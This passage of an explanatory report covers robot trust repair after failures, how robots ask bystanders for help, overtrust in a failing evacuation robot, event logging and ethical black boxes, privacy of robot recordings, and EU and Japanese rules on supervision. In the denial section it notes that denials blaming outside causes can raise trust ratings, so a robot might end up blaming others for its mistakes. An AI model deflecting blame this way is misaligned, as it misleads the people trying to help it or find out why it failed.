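| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time" | People forgive the robot |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong" | People blame something else |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number" | People understand what happened |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" | People think about the future instead |

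Participants rated their trust just before and just after each mistake. The choice of response accounted for 9% of the variation in how far trust fell after the first mistake, 5% after the second and 2% after the third. None of these figures is statistically significant, and with five groups of this size, chance alone would produce about 4% on average. A combined analysis did find some evidence that the effect of the responses changed from one mistake to the next. However, the experiment is poor evidence that any of the responses works well, even after the first mistake.

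The explanation was also weak because it gave no cause, only the fact that the serial number was wrong, which people could already see.

After the second mistake, promises limited the loss of trust among people who liked the idea of working with robots, but may have been the worst response for people who did not. Esterwood and Robert found no such pattern after the first or third mistake. They suggest that people are still deciding how far to trust the robot after its first mistake and reconsider after its third. But only one of the three tests was significant, so the result needs to be replicated before designers rely on it.

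The University of Michigan School of Information describes a larger experiment by the same two researchers, with 240 people. After three mistakes, none of the robot's four responses had fully restored its trustworthiness. Esterwood adds that denials did worst and the other three responses performed about equally. The team measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the experiment cannot show whether an apology worked at first and then stopped working.

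### What the experiments of 2025 and 2026 add

A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with a total of 3,763 participants. Each study compared at least one response with silence. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations did best, but that the overall effect on trust was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful." None of the analysis's three main findings concerns repeated mistakes, so it leaves open whether the effect fades as a robot keeps failing.

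In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied repeated failures with a real robot. Each of 54 participants solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it held the piece. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each failure once.

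Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure. It did not fall significantly further after the second or third, whether or not the failures were the same kind. In the warehouse, by contrast, each unrepaired mistake lowered trust by about a point. The warehouse team measured trust again before every mistake, so the two results are compatible if correct work between failures restores some of the lost trust.

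The robot responded to each failure in one of three ways. It said nothing; it apologised vaguely and asked the participant to make any repairs; or it apologised, named the failure and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece itself. When the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece, participants trusted it more after either spoken response than after silence, with no significant difference between the two. Neither spoken response helped after a freeze, when the robot was already moving again and there was nothing left to fix.

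This experiment cannot separate the effect of the exact explanation from that of the repair that came with it. Other work suggests the repair matters. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Lane and others in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), apologies improved how people felt about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's abilities. Pessimistic participants gave more weight to visible correction than to expressions of regret. Participants aged 18 to 24 quickly lost the trust the apology had restored, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. After only two errors, people became less willing to give the robot another task.

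The newer work therefore supports the fading claim only in part. Repeated errors make people less willing to rely on a robot, but a good response does not reliably lose its effect at the second or third failure. Nesset and others, also cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues, found that trust fell further when a robot failed again after promising to improve than when it failed again after saying nothing. A robot should promise an improvement only if someone has made the change it depends on, such as repairing a sensor.

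Experiments on denial have had conflicting results. Participants in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) felt more uncomfortable after a denial than after an apology or compensation. But in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denials, promises and justifications all worked. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed something outside the robot. A company that chose its robot's words by trust ratings alone could therefore end up with one that blames others for its own mistakes. This would mislead anyone trying to free the robot or find out why it failed.

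### How to ask for help

*Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot asked people for help after it failed. Nineteen pairs of people built Lego models while the robot carried bricks and instructions between them. A hidden operator drove the robot and made every second trip fail for about 20 minutes in the middle of the session. After each failure, the robot said it was lost and asked for a push to its docking station, said it had expected to find the person elsewhere and asked for a push in the right direction, or said it was stuck and asked for a push away from an obstacle.

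The pairs of participants helped the robot in all 112 failures, although one pair first ignored several requests and called the experimenter back in. Ratings of the robot's intelligence fell from about 3.7 to 3.4 out of five during the failures and then recovered, but the change was too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. Participants found the frequent requests annoying, especially when the robot needed help on the last trip.

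The perfect record is weak evidence of how many pedestrians would help, because these participants could not finish their models without the robot, had just watched the experimenter push it, and were in a paid study. The experiment is more useful for showing what went wrong when people tried to help. Several accidentally pressed the bumper, which locked the motor brakes and briefly left the robot unable to move. The robot had asked them for a push without saying where to put their hands. Six of the 38 participants wanted more concrete instructions, and two of those six wanted distances.

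Suppose a delivery robot has a front wheel caught in a drain. The puzzle robot's vague message ended with "If any fixes are needed, please make them." A passer-by who heard this would have to find the fault, decide whether the robot was safe to touch, and guess when the job was done. A usable request would be:

"My front left wheel is stuck in the drain. Please hold the yellow bar at my back and pull me one step towards you. My motors are off until you let go and step away."

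The first sentence lets the passer-by check the robot's diagnosis by looking at the wheel. The second gives one action, a place to hold well away from the bumper, and a distance. The third describes what the robot will do. Someone who cannot pull a heavy robot needs an alternative, such as a button that calls the operator.

A person trying to free a robot's stuck wheel needs to know where to pull, while an explanation of what caused a failure can help a customer decide whether to order again. For example, one explanation in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) is that a smudge on the robot's cameras caused a wrong delivery and that a staff member has since cleaned the lens.

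It is still uncertain how specific a robot's request for help must be. Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the vague and exact messages, but they did not test whether exact instructions led to better repairs, and in the exact version the robot corrected its own mistakes. They also cite LeMasurier and others, who found that detailed explanations restored more trust than general ones. A direct test would give two groups the same stuck robot but different instructions, then record how many people freed it, how long they took and how many pressed the wrong part.

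### People who follow a robot they have seen fail

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes a staged fire at Georgia Tech in which people trusted a failing robot too much. Designers usually worry that people will stop trusting a robot that fails. The remotely controlled robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", led volunteers to a conference room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. With several others it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

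All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it make mistakes, according to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed it, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, which means 11 of the 16 people in other versions of the test followed it. In one of these versions, the robot directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still went. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the team found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

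The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure. They also considered that the volunteers may not have felt in danger, may have been polite, or may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. If so, the result overstates how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire. It would still matter for other robots in public, because passers-by are usually not in danger either when a robot asks them for a push, and they may also comply out of politeness.

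Simulations gave a different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people chose whether to use a robot's guidance in a virtual maze. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes earlier. A designer relying on those simulations would expect people to be much warier than the volunteers in the smoke were.

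What a robot says to repair trust can also worsen excessive trust. *When Robots Say No* cites a simulated evacuation in which attempting the repair straight after the robot's mistake did not lead more people to follow it, but doing so when the robot asked people to trust it again did. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot whose directions differed from the movement of the crowd. This is useful if the robot is leading them to a better exit, but dangerous if it is lost. The goal should therefore be to match people's trust to the robot's current reliability, which sometimes means reducing their trust.

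This means that a bystander who is handed control of a robot is a poor safeguard against its mistakes. A robot that has misjudged its surroundings will probably also give the wrong instructions. If it reports a wheel jammed against a kerb when the wheel is actually against somebody's foot, a passer-by who trusts the robot may push before looking. The Lego builders also tended to reuse instructions. When the robot had a real, unplanned fault, they tried what it had told them to do for earlier faults.

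A robot should therefore ask bystanders only for actions that are safe even if its diagnosis is wrong. It can ask them to look first, for example by saying "Please check that nobody is touching my wheels", and it should never direct them into a road. If the first attempt fails, the robot should stop giving instructions and connect the bystander to an operator. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly recommends that repeated errors automatically trigger extra checks, human confirmation or a safer fallback. The operator should ask what the bystander can see before telling them what to do.

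### What staged failures can and cannot show

Staging a failure lets researchers change one sentence the robot says and keep everything else the same. On the street, people's reactions to a robot's apology also depend on the weather, the length of the delay and whether they were already late. Random assignment evens out such differences between groups, so experiments are good at showing that one response works better than another in a particular setting. They are much less reliable for predicting how many people will help a robot or keep using it.

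Most of these encounters were short. The warehouse study took 15 to 25 minutes and the six puzzles about half an hour, which is too short to show how people respond to an unreliable robot they pass every morning. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research by Alzahrani and others in which trust grew over several sessions even though the robot's error rate stayed constant. People may learn which mistakes to expect, so a single-session study could overstate how much a failure damages trust in the long run.

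The volunteers also had reasons to be patient. Tabatabaei's team told its participants to expect minor errors and chose failures that could not hurt anyone. Bajones and colleagues told their pairs that the study was a test of navigation. Someone who has volunteered to test a robot will probably forgive a wrong turn more readily than a wheelchair user will forgive a robot for blocking a ramp.

Questionnaires are another weakness, because what people report can differ from what they do. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, participants' behaviour in a game showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice, but their questionnaire answers favoured the default voice. Lee and colleagues asked people to imagine how satisfied a fictional customer would be, which is even weaker evidence of how people behave. The evacuation study measured behaviour in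 a real building, but its participants were volunteers.

Many of the robots existed only on a screen, and researchers dispute how much this matters. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the view that a robot's behaviour matters as much as its physical form. That may be true when a robot apologises, but researchers cannot use a virtual robot to test whether somebody grabs the bumper.

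The finding best supported outside the laboratory is that people will help a robot, as they did in Pittsburgh and Tallinn. Bajones and colleagues also cite a project in which pedestrians helped a robot find its way. The Pittsburgh office workers' answers also give some support to the finding that repeated requests for help annoy people.

Experiments with volunteers produced the rankings of apologies, explanations and promises, as well as the findings on how repeated failures affect trust and how people tend to follow a failing guide robot in a fire. Recordings of a deployed robot's real errors can show how people react, but they cannot easily show which words would have worked better. A delivery company could test that by randomly assigning two differently worded requests for help across its fleet. It would compare how long each robot stayed stuck, how often helpers did what it asked, and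 how often anyone touched the wrong part. The test would not need questionnaires or staged failures.

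## Recording encounters: airport cleaners, a coffee robot and a data recorder

A company that wants to compare two requests for help across its fleet needs to record what happens each time a robot gets stuck. The company can film the robot from outside, record people with the robot's own cameras and microphones, or read the robot's event log. An outside camera captures what people do but not why the robot stopped, while the log records why it stopped but not what people did.

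### Filming cleaning robots at an airport

*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) studies two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, in three public areas of a large European airport. Brown and Pelikan followed the robots with handheld cameras, and in one session they also fixed a 360-degree camera to the larger robot. They collected six hours of video.

The team watched all of the footage, about 360 minutes, and picked out 40 incidents that had gone wrong, gone especially smoothly, or looked unusual or typical. After discussing these, they transcribed 22 clips of up to a minute each, so the most detailed analysis covers at most 22 minutes.

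Their method draws on conversation analysis, which researchers also use to study how people take turns speaking. The analyst writes down who did what and when, and treats each person's action as evidence of how they understood the previous one. Timing can change what a movement means. For example, a pedestrian who steps aside is either making room for a robot or dodging it, depending on whether they move before it turns or a second later.

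One encounter began when a couple and, separately, a mother and child were crossing a hall towards a robot:

1. The robot could probably have driven on and left their path before they arrived. Instead, it stopped directly in front of them.
2. Both pairs stopped too.
3. For a few seconds nobody moved, and the robot gave no sign of what it would do.
4. The pedestrians set off, the couple on one side of the robot and the mother and child on the other.
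5. Just after they set off, the robot started again and moved into the path of the mother and child.
6. The mother pulled the child by the hand, and they almost ran to get past. The couple turned to stare at the robot.

The trouble came from the order of steps 4 and 5. If the robot had moved first, the pedestrians could have waited for it. Instead, it stopped as if to give way, then moved just after they did. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier work on self-driving cars.

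The robot's event log might show nothing wrong here, just an obstacle, a stop, a wait and a restart, with no collision. Only the video shows a mother hurrying her child out of the way. It also suggests that after stopping in front of people, a robot should stay still once they start to pass. In a steady stream of passengers, a robot with that rule might never start moving again, so it would also need to work at quieter times.

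### What passengers and staff did for the robots

At a café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue of three, although the gap led only to the counter. The man in front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back to make room. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person widened the gap further, but the robot turned and went round the queue, and the third person had to move out of its way.

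A robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from the doors of a toilet, where people were waiting for their companions. It drove towards the space between a couple and the bags at their feet, and they snatched up the bags and stepped back. An obstacle detector can detect a person and a suitcase without recognising that the suitcase belongs to the person. The robot later stopped in front of the door.

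The cleaners swept under benches, where the robots could not go, and sometimes recleaned areas a robot had already covered. They took manual control when a robot got too close to people. At one gate, a robot was sweeping an empty area when passengers began to leave a plane. It got stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley, and a supervisor had to drive it away. Brown and colleagues report that the robots saved the cleaners time but also gave them the new job of looking after the robots.

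The airport video is more useful for showing what a designer should change than for measuring how often such problems occur, because the team chose clips that showed the problems clearly. The cameras may also have drawn attention to the robots. To measure rates, a team has to label every encounter in a sample, as the researchers in the Osaka mall did for their statistical model of abuse. Most of the disruptions in the airport video were brief, and the robots mostly avoided collisions.

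### A coffee robot that recorded its customers

People can notice failures that a robot's sensors miss. If a coffee robot brews without a capsule, it may complete every movement correctly, but the customer can see that the cup contains only hot water. If software could recognise the customer's reaction, the robot could detect that something had gone wrong.

For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, to see how people react outside a laboratory. Customers ordered on a touchscreen, and the arm loaded a capsule, placed a cup, pressed the button and delivered the drink. Researchers were present only to restock. Two cameras and a microphone recorded the customers, and a third camera paused the arm if somebody reached into its workspace.

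The team programmed the robot to make four kinds of error at random, at most one per coffee. It could leave out the capsule, leave out the cup, fail to press the button, or fail to pick up the finished drink. It then corrected the error, so customers got what they had paid for. The robot also made unplanned errors, which it could not correct by itself.

The recordings cover 49 people in 39 interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. Twenty-five of the interactions contained a total of 43 errors.

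Two coders reviewed the video and audio together. For each error, they marked the first moment a customer could have noticed it and the first visible or audible reaction. They also labelled expressions, movements and phone use, and rated each sentence on whether it concerned the robot and whether it added information.

### How well reactions reveal an error

Customers reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. Reactions would be less useful for detecting errors than this rate suggests, because the coders knew when each error had happened and could look for a reaction after it. A robot would have to infer an error from a reaction, and many of the same reactions also occurred when nothing had gone wrong.

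| Reaction | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot physically | 44% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

If the robot treated every smile as a sign of an error, it would correctly detect about 26 errors and raise at least 24 false alarms, since customers smiled outside errors in 24 interactions, possibly more than once in each. If it responded only when somebody tried to help, it would raise no false alarms in this sample but would miss 24 of the 43 errors. Stiber and colleagues did not run a detector in the hallway, so its accuracy there is unknown.

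On average, the first reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error. The delays varied widely, so a few very late reactions probably account for much of that average. The longer the delay, the more likely it is that something else caused the reaction. A slow reaction may also come too late to prevent further errors. In one case, the robot dropped a capsule, made the movements of loading it anyway, closed the machine and brewed hot water. The customer first said "Oh no" and fully explained the problem only as the robot carried on.

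Whether customers were alone or in a group made the biggest difference to how much they said. Groups gave useful details about 22 of 23 errors, compared with 3 of 20 for people on their own. But groups also spoke more than four irrelevant sentences a minute, and fewer than three that added information about the robot or the task. Software that relied on customers' comments to detect errors would therefore miss most of those that happened in front of a lone customer, and with groups it would have to separate useful remarks from irrelevant ones.

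Some reactions were misleading even when they concerned the robot. A few customers thought it had made a mistake when it deliberately took two cups to keep the drink from feeling too hot. Others who had seen an earlier error reacted when the robot got the same step right. Three of the seven people who started repeat visits paid less attention, for example by walking away or looking at their phones, so reactions may become a weaker signal as a robot becomes familiar.

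A customer's reaction is therefore a better reason for the robot to check for a problem than to change what it is doing. If a customer grimaces or reaches for the machine, the robot could pause and ask whether something is wrong, or send a short clip to an operator. This will probably work less well for a delivery robot on a pavement. The coffee customers knew what the robot was supposed to do and had a reason to watch it, but a pedestrian cannot tell whether a delivery robot has taken the wrong street.

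### What an ethical black box stores

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The standard is voluntary, unlike the logging that some laws require of automated cars. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

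The recorder holds one record that identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person with contact details. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest describe the robot's operation:

| Data | Default timing |
|---|---|
| Commanded and actual motor positions, and short-range sensor readings | Every 2 seconds |
| Camera images | Every 10 seconds, or less often |
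| Users' commands and the robot's replies | When they occur |

The draft also has fields for battery level, touch, movement, temperature, sound clips and wireless signal. A decision code gives the robot's next action, such as turning left, and can include the reason. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

Nearly all the draft's operational fields are optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any decisions. The default interval between readings is also long, at two seconds, and a recorder using it could easily have missed the Cruise car's first stop, which lasted a twentieth of a second. A robot should therefore also write a record whenever it starts, stops or changes its decision.

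Timestamps need checking too. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is stamped 08:40:27, the same time as an earlier "Halt". This is presumably a copying error, but in a real log an investigator would have to work out whether the two commands had clashed. Numbering the records in order would help.

### Investigating a staged accident

Researchers staged accidents to find out how such a log would work in an investigation. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), from the same research programme, planned three, with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues describe one they ran in Bristol that February. The robot was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things.

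In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton and scuffles with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and he says the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands to protect himself. The actors playing witnesses knew only their own parts. Two investigators, who knew nothing of the plot, arrived afterwards to inspect the scene, interview everyone and read the log.

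The log contained 12 values a second, covering muscle signals, commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. All of them fell to zero when Paul had his accident. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, which was correct because the organisers had disconnected it.

They could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The two men's accounts conflicted. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which favoured Paul, but an unplanned fault had stopped the muscle sensors' data from reaching the recorder.

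Afterwards, the team recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. Without one, a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder has failed. The exoskeleton sent its data to a laptop by Bluetooth, so a lost connection could also have interrupted a heartbeat. The recorder should also log the state of the connection for this reason.

The witnesses supplied most of the explanation. No sensor recorded the argument, the manager's advice or Paul's decision to work unsupervised, and it was the paramedic who reported that the stiff frame had delayed treatment. These accounts led to recommendations about supervision, power failures and keeping colleagues at a distance.

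The investigators later thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because logs are persuasive but "tell only part of the story". One compromise is for investigators to hear witnesses' unprompted accounts, then read the log, then ask the witnesses about particular moments.

Context can also be lost if nobody writes it down, so Liang and colleagues recommend that attendants note anything unusual at the site. One of them ran a robot in a university rotunda, where people stayed inside longer than usual on a rainy day. Someone with only the recordings might have thought the robot was holding their attention.

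### Reading a log

Suppose a delivery robot meets a parked bicycle on a kerb ramp, asks for help, and ends up two metres away. Its log might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:06 | Wheels: commanded 1.2 m/s, actual 1.2 m/s; position: kerb ramp; in control: robot | The robot was driving itself normally |
| 14:02:08 | Decision: stop; reason: bicycle 0.9 m ahead; image saved | Why it stopped, and whether the image agrees |
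| 14:02:38 | Decision: ask for help; reason: no path for 30 seconds; spoken message 4 | What people nearby heard |
| 14:02:39 | Request sent to operators; connection good | When the wait for an operator began |
| 14:03:12 to 14:03:19 | Wheels: commanded 0, actual 0.3 m/s; heartbeat normal | Something other than the motors moved the robot |
| 14:03:41 | Operator 17 connects; position: 2.1 m from stop | The operator arrived after the robot had moved |
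| 14:03:55 | Operator 17 approves a path; decision: resume | Who let the robot continue |

The robot blocked the ramp for about a minute, and the operator took 62 seconds to connect. The most useful entry shows the wheels turning although the robot had commanded them to stay still. A reader who saw only the commands would think the robot never moved, and one who saw only the actual speed would think it drove away by itself.

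Investigators cannot tell from the log whether somebody pushed the robot or it rolled down the ramp. Images taken every ten seconds, at 14:03:10 and 14:03:20, would miss the whole movement, so the robot should also save an image whenever its wheels turn without a command. If a witness reported that a man shoved the robot with his foot because a wheelchair user was waiting in the road, the event would be a safety incident rather than a routine intervention.

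The draft standard has fields for the wheels, decisions, spoken replies, images and wireless signal. Manufacturers would have to use its free fields to record position, the operator's identity and who is in control.

### Consent from people passing by

Recordings that explain more about an encounter usually also capture more about people who did not choose to be recorded. At the airport, Brown and colleagues had written permission from the airport authority and consent from the cleaners who guided them. They did not ask the hundreds of passers-by for consent. Instead, they wore signs, put one on the robot, turned the camera away from anyone who seemed uncomfortable, and blurred faces in the published images. Nobody asked them to withdraw a recording, but people hurrying to a gate have little time to read a sign and object.

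The coffee team used a stricter consent process. It posted signs explaining that anyone who stepped over a taped line would be on camera, asked customers for consent on the touchscreen, and kept only recordings with a completed consent form. The camera that detected arrivals stored nothing. This protected passers-by better but limited the study to people willing to order. The team collected about one complete interaction every three hours, which it attributes partly to the location.

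Liang and colleagues advise teams to plan data protection and storage before a robot arrives, and to keep checking that people can see the signs. They also suggest blurring faces before moving video files to another computer. This limits the damage from a leak, but makes it harder to find someone in the footage if they later want it deleted, so the signs should ask people to note the time and place.

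Delivery robots move among the public, so they cannot be kept behind a taped line. Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists video and audio among the data its robots collect, and says the company's uses of data include training AI models. The state privacy rights the notice offers Americans do not cover information collected in public spaces. In Australia, by contrast, Serve says its robots' microphones record only when a safety event triggers them. Robots there carry a QR code that links to the notice, and people can ask for access to recordings that identify them.

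Even customers may not know what a robot records. *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers’ Faces, Sharing Biometric Data* (Heather, 2026) reports that two men filed class actions against Coco and Serve in Chicago in October 2026. The men allege that the robots measured their faces and hands without consent when they collected their orders. Both companies dispute this.

### Who sees the recordings, and for how long

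Operators need clear images to help a robot, but they rarely need to recognise anybody. Coco told customers in its *Privacy Policy* (2022) that an operator would watch the robot's video live and that staff might review it later. Starship's remote assistants get a lower-resolution feed that hides people's identities, according to the company's *What can we help you with?* page. Low resolution might also hide a trapped foot or a bicycle, which blurring faces would not, so an operator should be able to request a sharper image for a stated reason. The log should record each request.

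Companies also differ in how long they keep recordings. Knightscope's *Data Privacy Policy* limits storage of raw video on its security robots to 30 days, after which new video overwrites it. Starship says its robots generally discard high-resolution images after a very short time. Serve gives no fixed period and says only that retention depends on legal claims, regulations and contracts.

How long to keep still images is mostly a choice about privacy and evidence, because they need little storage. The sample image in the ethical black box draft takes up 307,200 bytes. Saving one image that size every ten seconds over a 14-hour day would take about 1.5 gigabytes, or 46 gigabytes a month, which fits on an ordinary memory card.

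### When the police want footage

Police can use a robot's recordings for purposes unrelated to its safety. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* reports that Serve gave Los Angeles police video of two men trying to steal one of its robots in 2023. An employee, whom later emails identified as the robot's remote driver, first sent the video voluntarily. Serve supplied footage again months later under a subpoena, and a court convicted the men. A detective on the case said that police could not have identified them without the video.

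The police department said it received such footage only when the robot company was the victim of a crime, according to a statement quoted in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (Quintana, 2023). The statement described the department's practice at the time and did not limit future requests. Chris Gilliard, an expert on surveillance, asked 404 Media what a company would do if police wanted footage of a whole area.

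In its current notice, Serve promises to release robot recordings only in response to "valid legal process", which seems to rule out a voluntary email like the one in 2023. But a more general clause allows the company to share personal information to protect its own rights, property or safety. In its 2022 policy, Coco explicitly reserves the right to share data about crimes against the company with police.

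Deleting footage early protects bystanders more reliably than promising to scrutinise requests for it, because a company can't hand over what it no longer has. But early deletion can also destroy evidence that an injured pedestrian needs. One solution is to delete footage on a fixed date but keep the minutes around any collision, abrupt stop or call for help. Pedestrians should also be able to use a number on the robot to ask for footage to be kept, so that the company isn't alone in deciding which evidence to keep.

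## What laws and standards require of supervision and logs

Companies mostly decide for themselves how long to keep footage from their robots. Lawmakers have begun to settle other questions, such as whether somebody must watch a robot, what that person may do, and which records the authorities can demand. The European Union regulates these robots as machines. Japan and South Korea treat small robots on the pavement much like pedestrians, and in the United States the rules vary by state and city.

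### The European Union's supervisor

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers delivery and cleaning robots but not robotaxis, because it excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

Until an amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, a manufacturer whose machine relied on AI for safety faced the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must now add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The rules on supervision start about a year and a half before that deadline.

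The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can carry out its essential safety functions without a person permanently involved. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", meaning a device through which a remote supervisor receives information or alerts and gives limited orders. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the function must meet several conditions:

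- It gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- It alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that call for intervention.
- It lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and nothing else.
- It accepts those orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
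- If it is not active, the machine cannot operate.

Management by exception is therefore lawful if the alerts are good enough. That condition is hard to meet because a robot can obstruct people without having a fault to report, as the one that blocked the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh did.

The short list of permitted orders also leaves the status of remote assistance unclear. Approving a path round a parked bicycle might count as an order to start, but steering the robot round it would not. The regulation treats anyone who guides a machine by remote control as a driver, and separate rules apply. A remotely driven machine must stop by itself if, for example, the driver loses control or a validation signal fails to arrive in time. A company whose staff both advise and steer would have to design for both roles.

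The regulation partly allows for cases where stopping is unsafe. If a lost connection counts as an inactive supervisory function, a delivery robot that loses its signal halfway across a crossing must stop operating. But the manufacturer must also ensure that a communication failure creates no hazard, so the robot needs a way to get off the road before it stops.

Whatever the supervisor orders, the machine must still perform its own safety functions. This requirement would help if a supervisor told a robot to drive into someone its sensors could detect, but would help much less with a wrong answer like the one about the school bus in Austin.

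Manufacturers must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress, taking into account principles such as avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and avoiding a work rate set by the machine. These principles address two common complaints about remote supervision, long hours of watching screens and a constant queue of requests from robots. However, these duties concern the design of the machine. The company that buys the robots can still assign one tired person to supervise them, however well the manufacturer has designed the supervision screen. The regulation leaves member states free to protect people during a machine's use, so a staffing rule would more naturally come from national law.

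### What European logs must contain

The regulation requires control systems to keep a tracing log of "an intervention" and of each version of safety software for five years after the upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year.

In the five-year rule, "intervention" probably means a legitimate or illegitimate change to a machine's software or hardware, as it does elsewhere in the regulation. On that reading, the log would not have to record an operator freeing a robot from a drain. The one-year rule comes closer to requiring the event logs that investigators need, but it does not cover robots that follow fixed, hand-written rules.

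Both records exist only to prove that the machine complies with the regulation, after a reasoned request from a national authority. These provisions give an injured pedestrian no right to see them. The regulation does not require an ethical black box, which would record far more.

CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine-tool industry, urged the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, the request included the five-year log requirement. In August 2026, EUROGIP still gave 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation takes effect.

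### Japan's remote drivers

Japan has had rules for "remotely operated small vehicles" since 1 April 2023. The rules, summarised in the economy ministry's (METI's) *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*, limit the vehicles to 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, not counting sensors, and to 6 km/h. They must travel where pedestrians do, obey pedestrian signals and give way to people on foot. Each needs a clearly coloured emergency stop button that people can easily reach from the front and the back.

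Japanese law requires that a remote operator be able to drive the robot as well as stop it. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) explains that the operator must be able to make the robot go forwards, reverse, turn, change speed and stop. Software may help by braking or avoiding obstacles, but a robot that nobody can steer remotely does not qualify as a remotely operated small vehicle. The EU forbids remote driving as part of the supervisory function, so a manufacturer selling one robot in both markets would need remote driving controls for Japan, and would have to disable them in Europe or meet the rules for drivers there.

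A company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission at least a week before its robots start operating. According to the circular from Kagoshima, police need to know in advance whom to contact because the person in charge is not beside the robot. One notification covers continued use of the same route. Shimane Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務処理要領について* (2024) states that officers collect technical documents to know what is on the road, not to judge whether it is safe. They can accept a manufacturer's specification in place of a certificate from the industry association.

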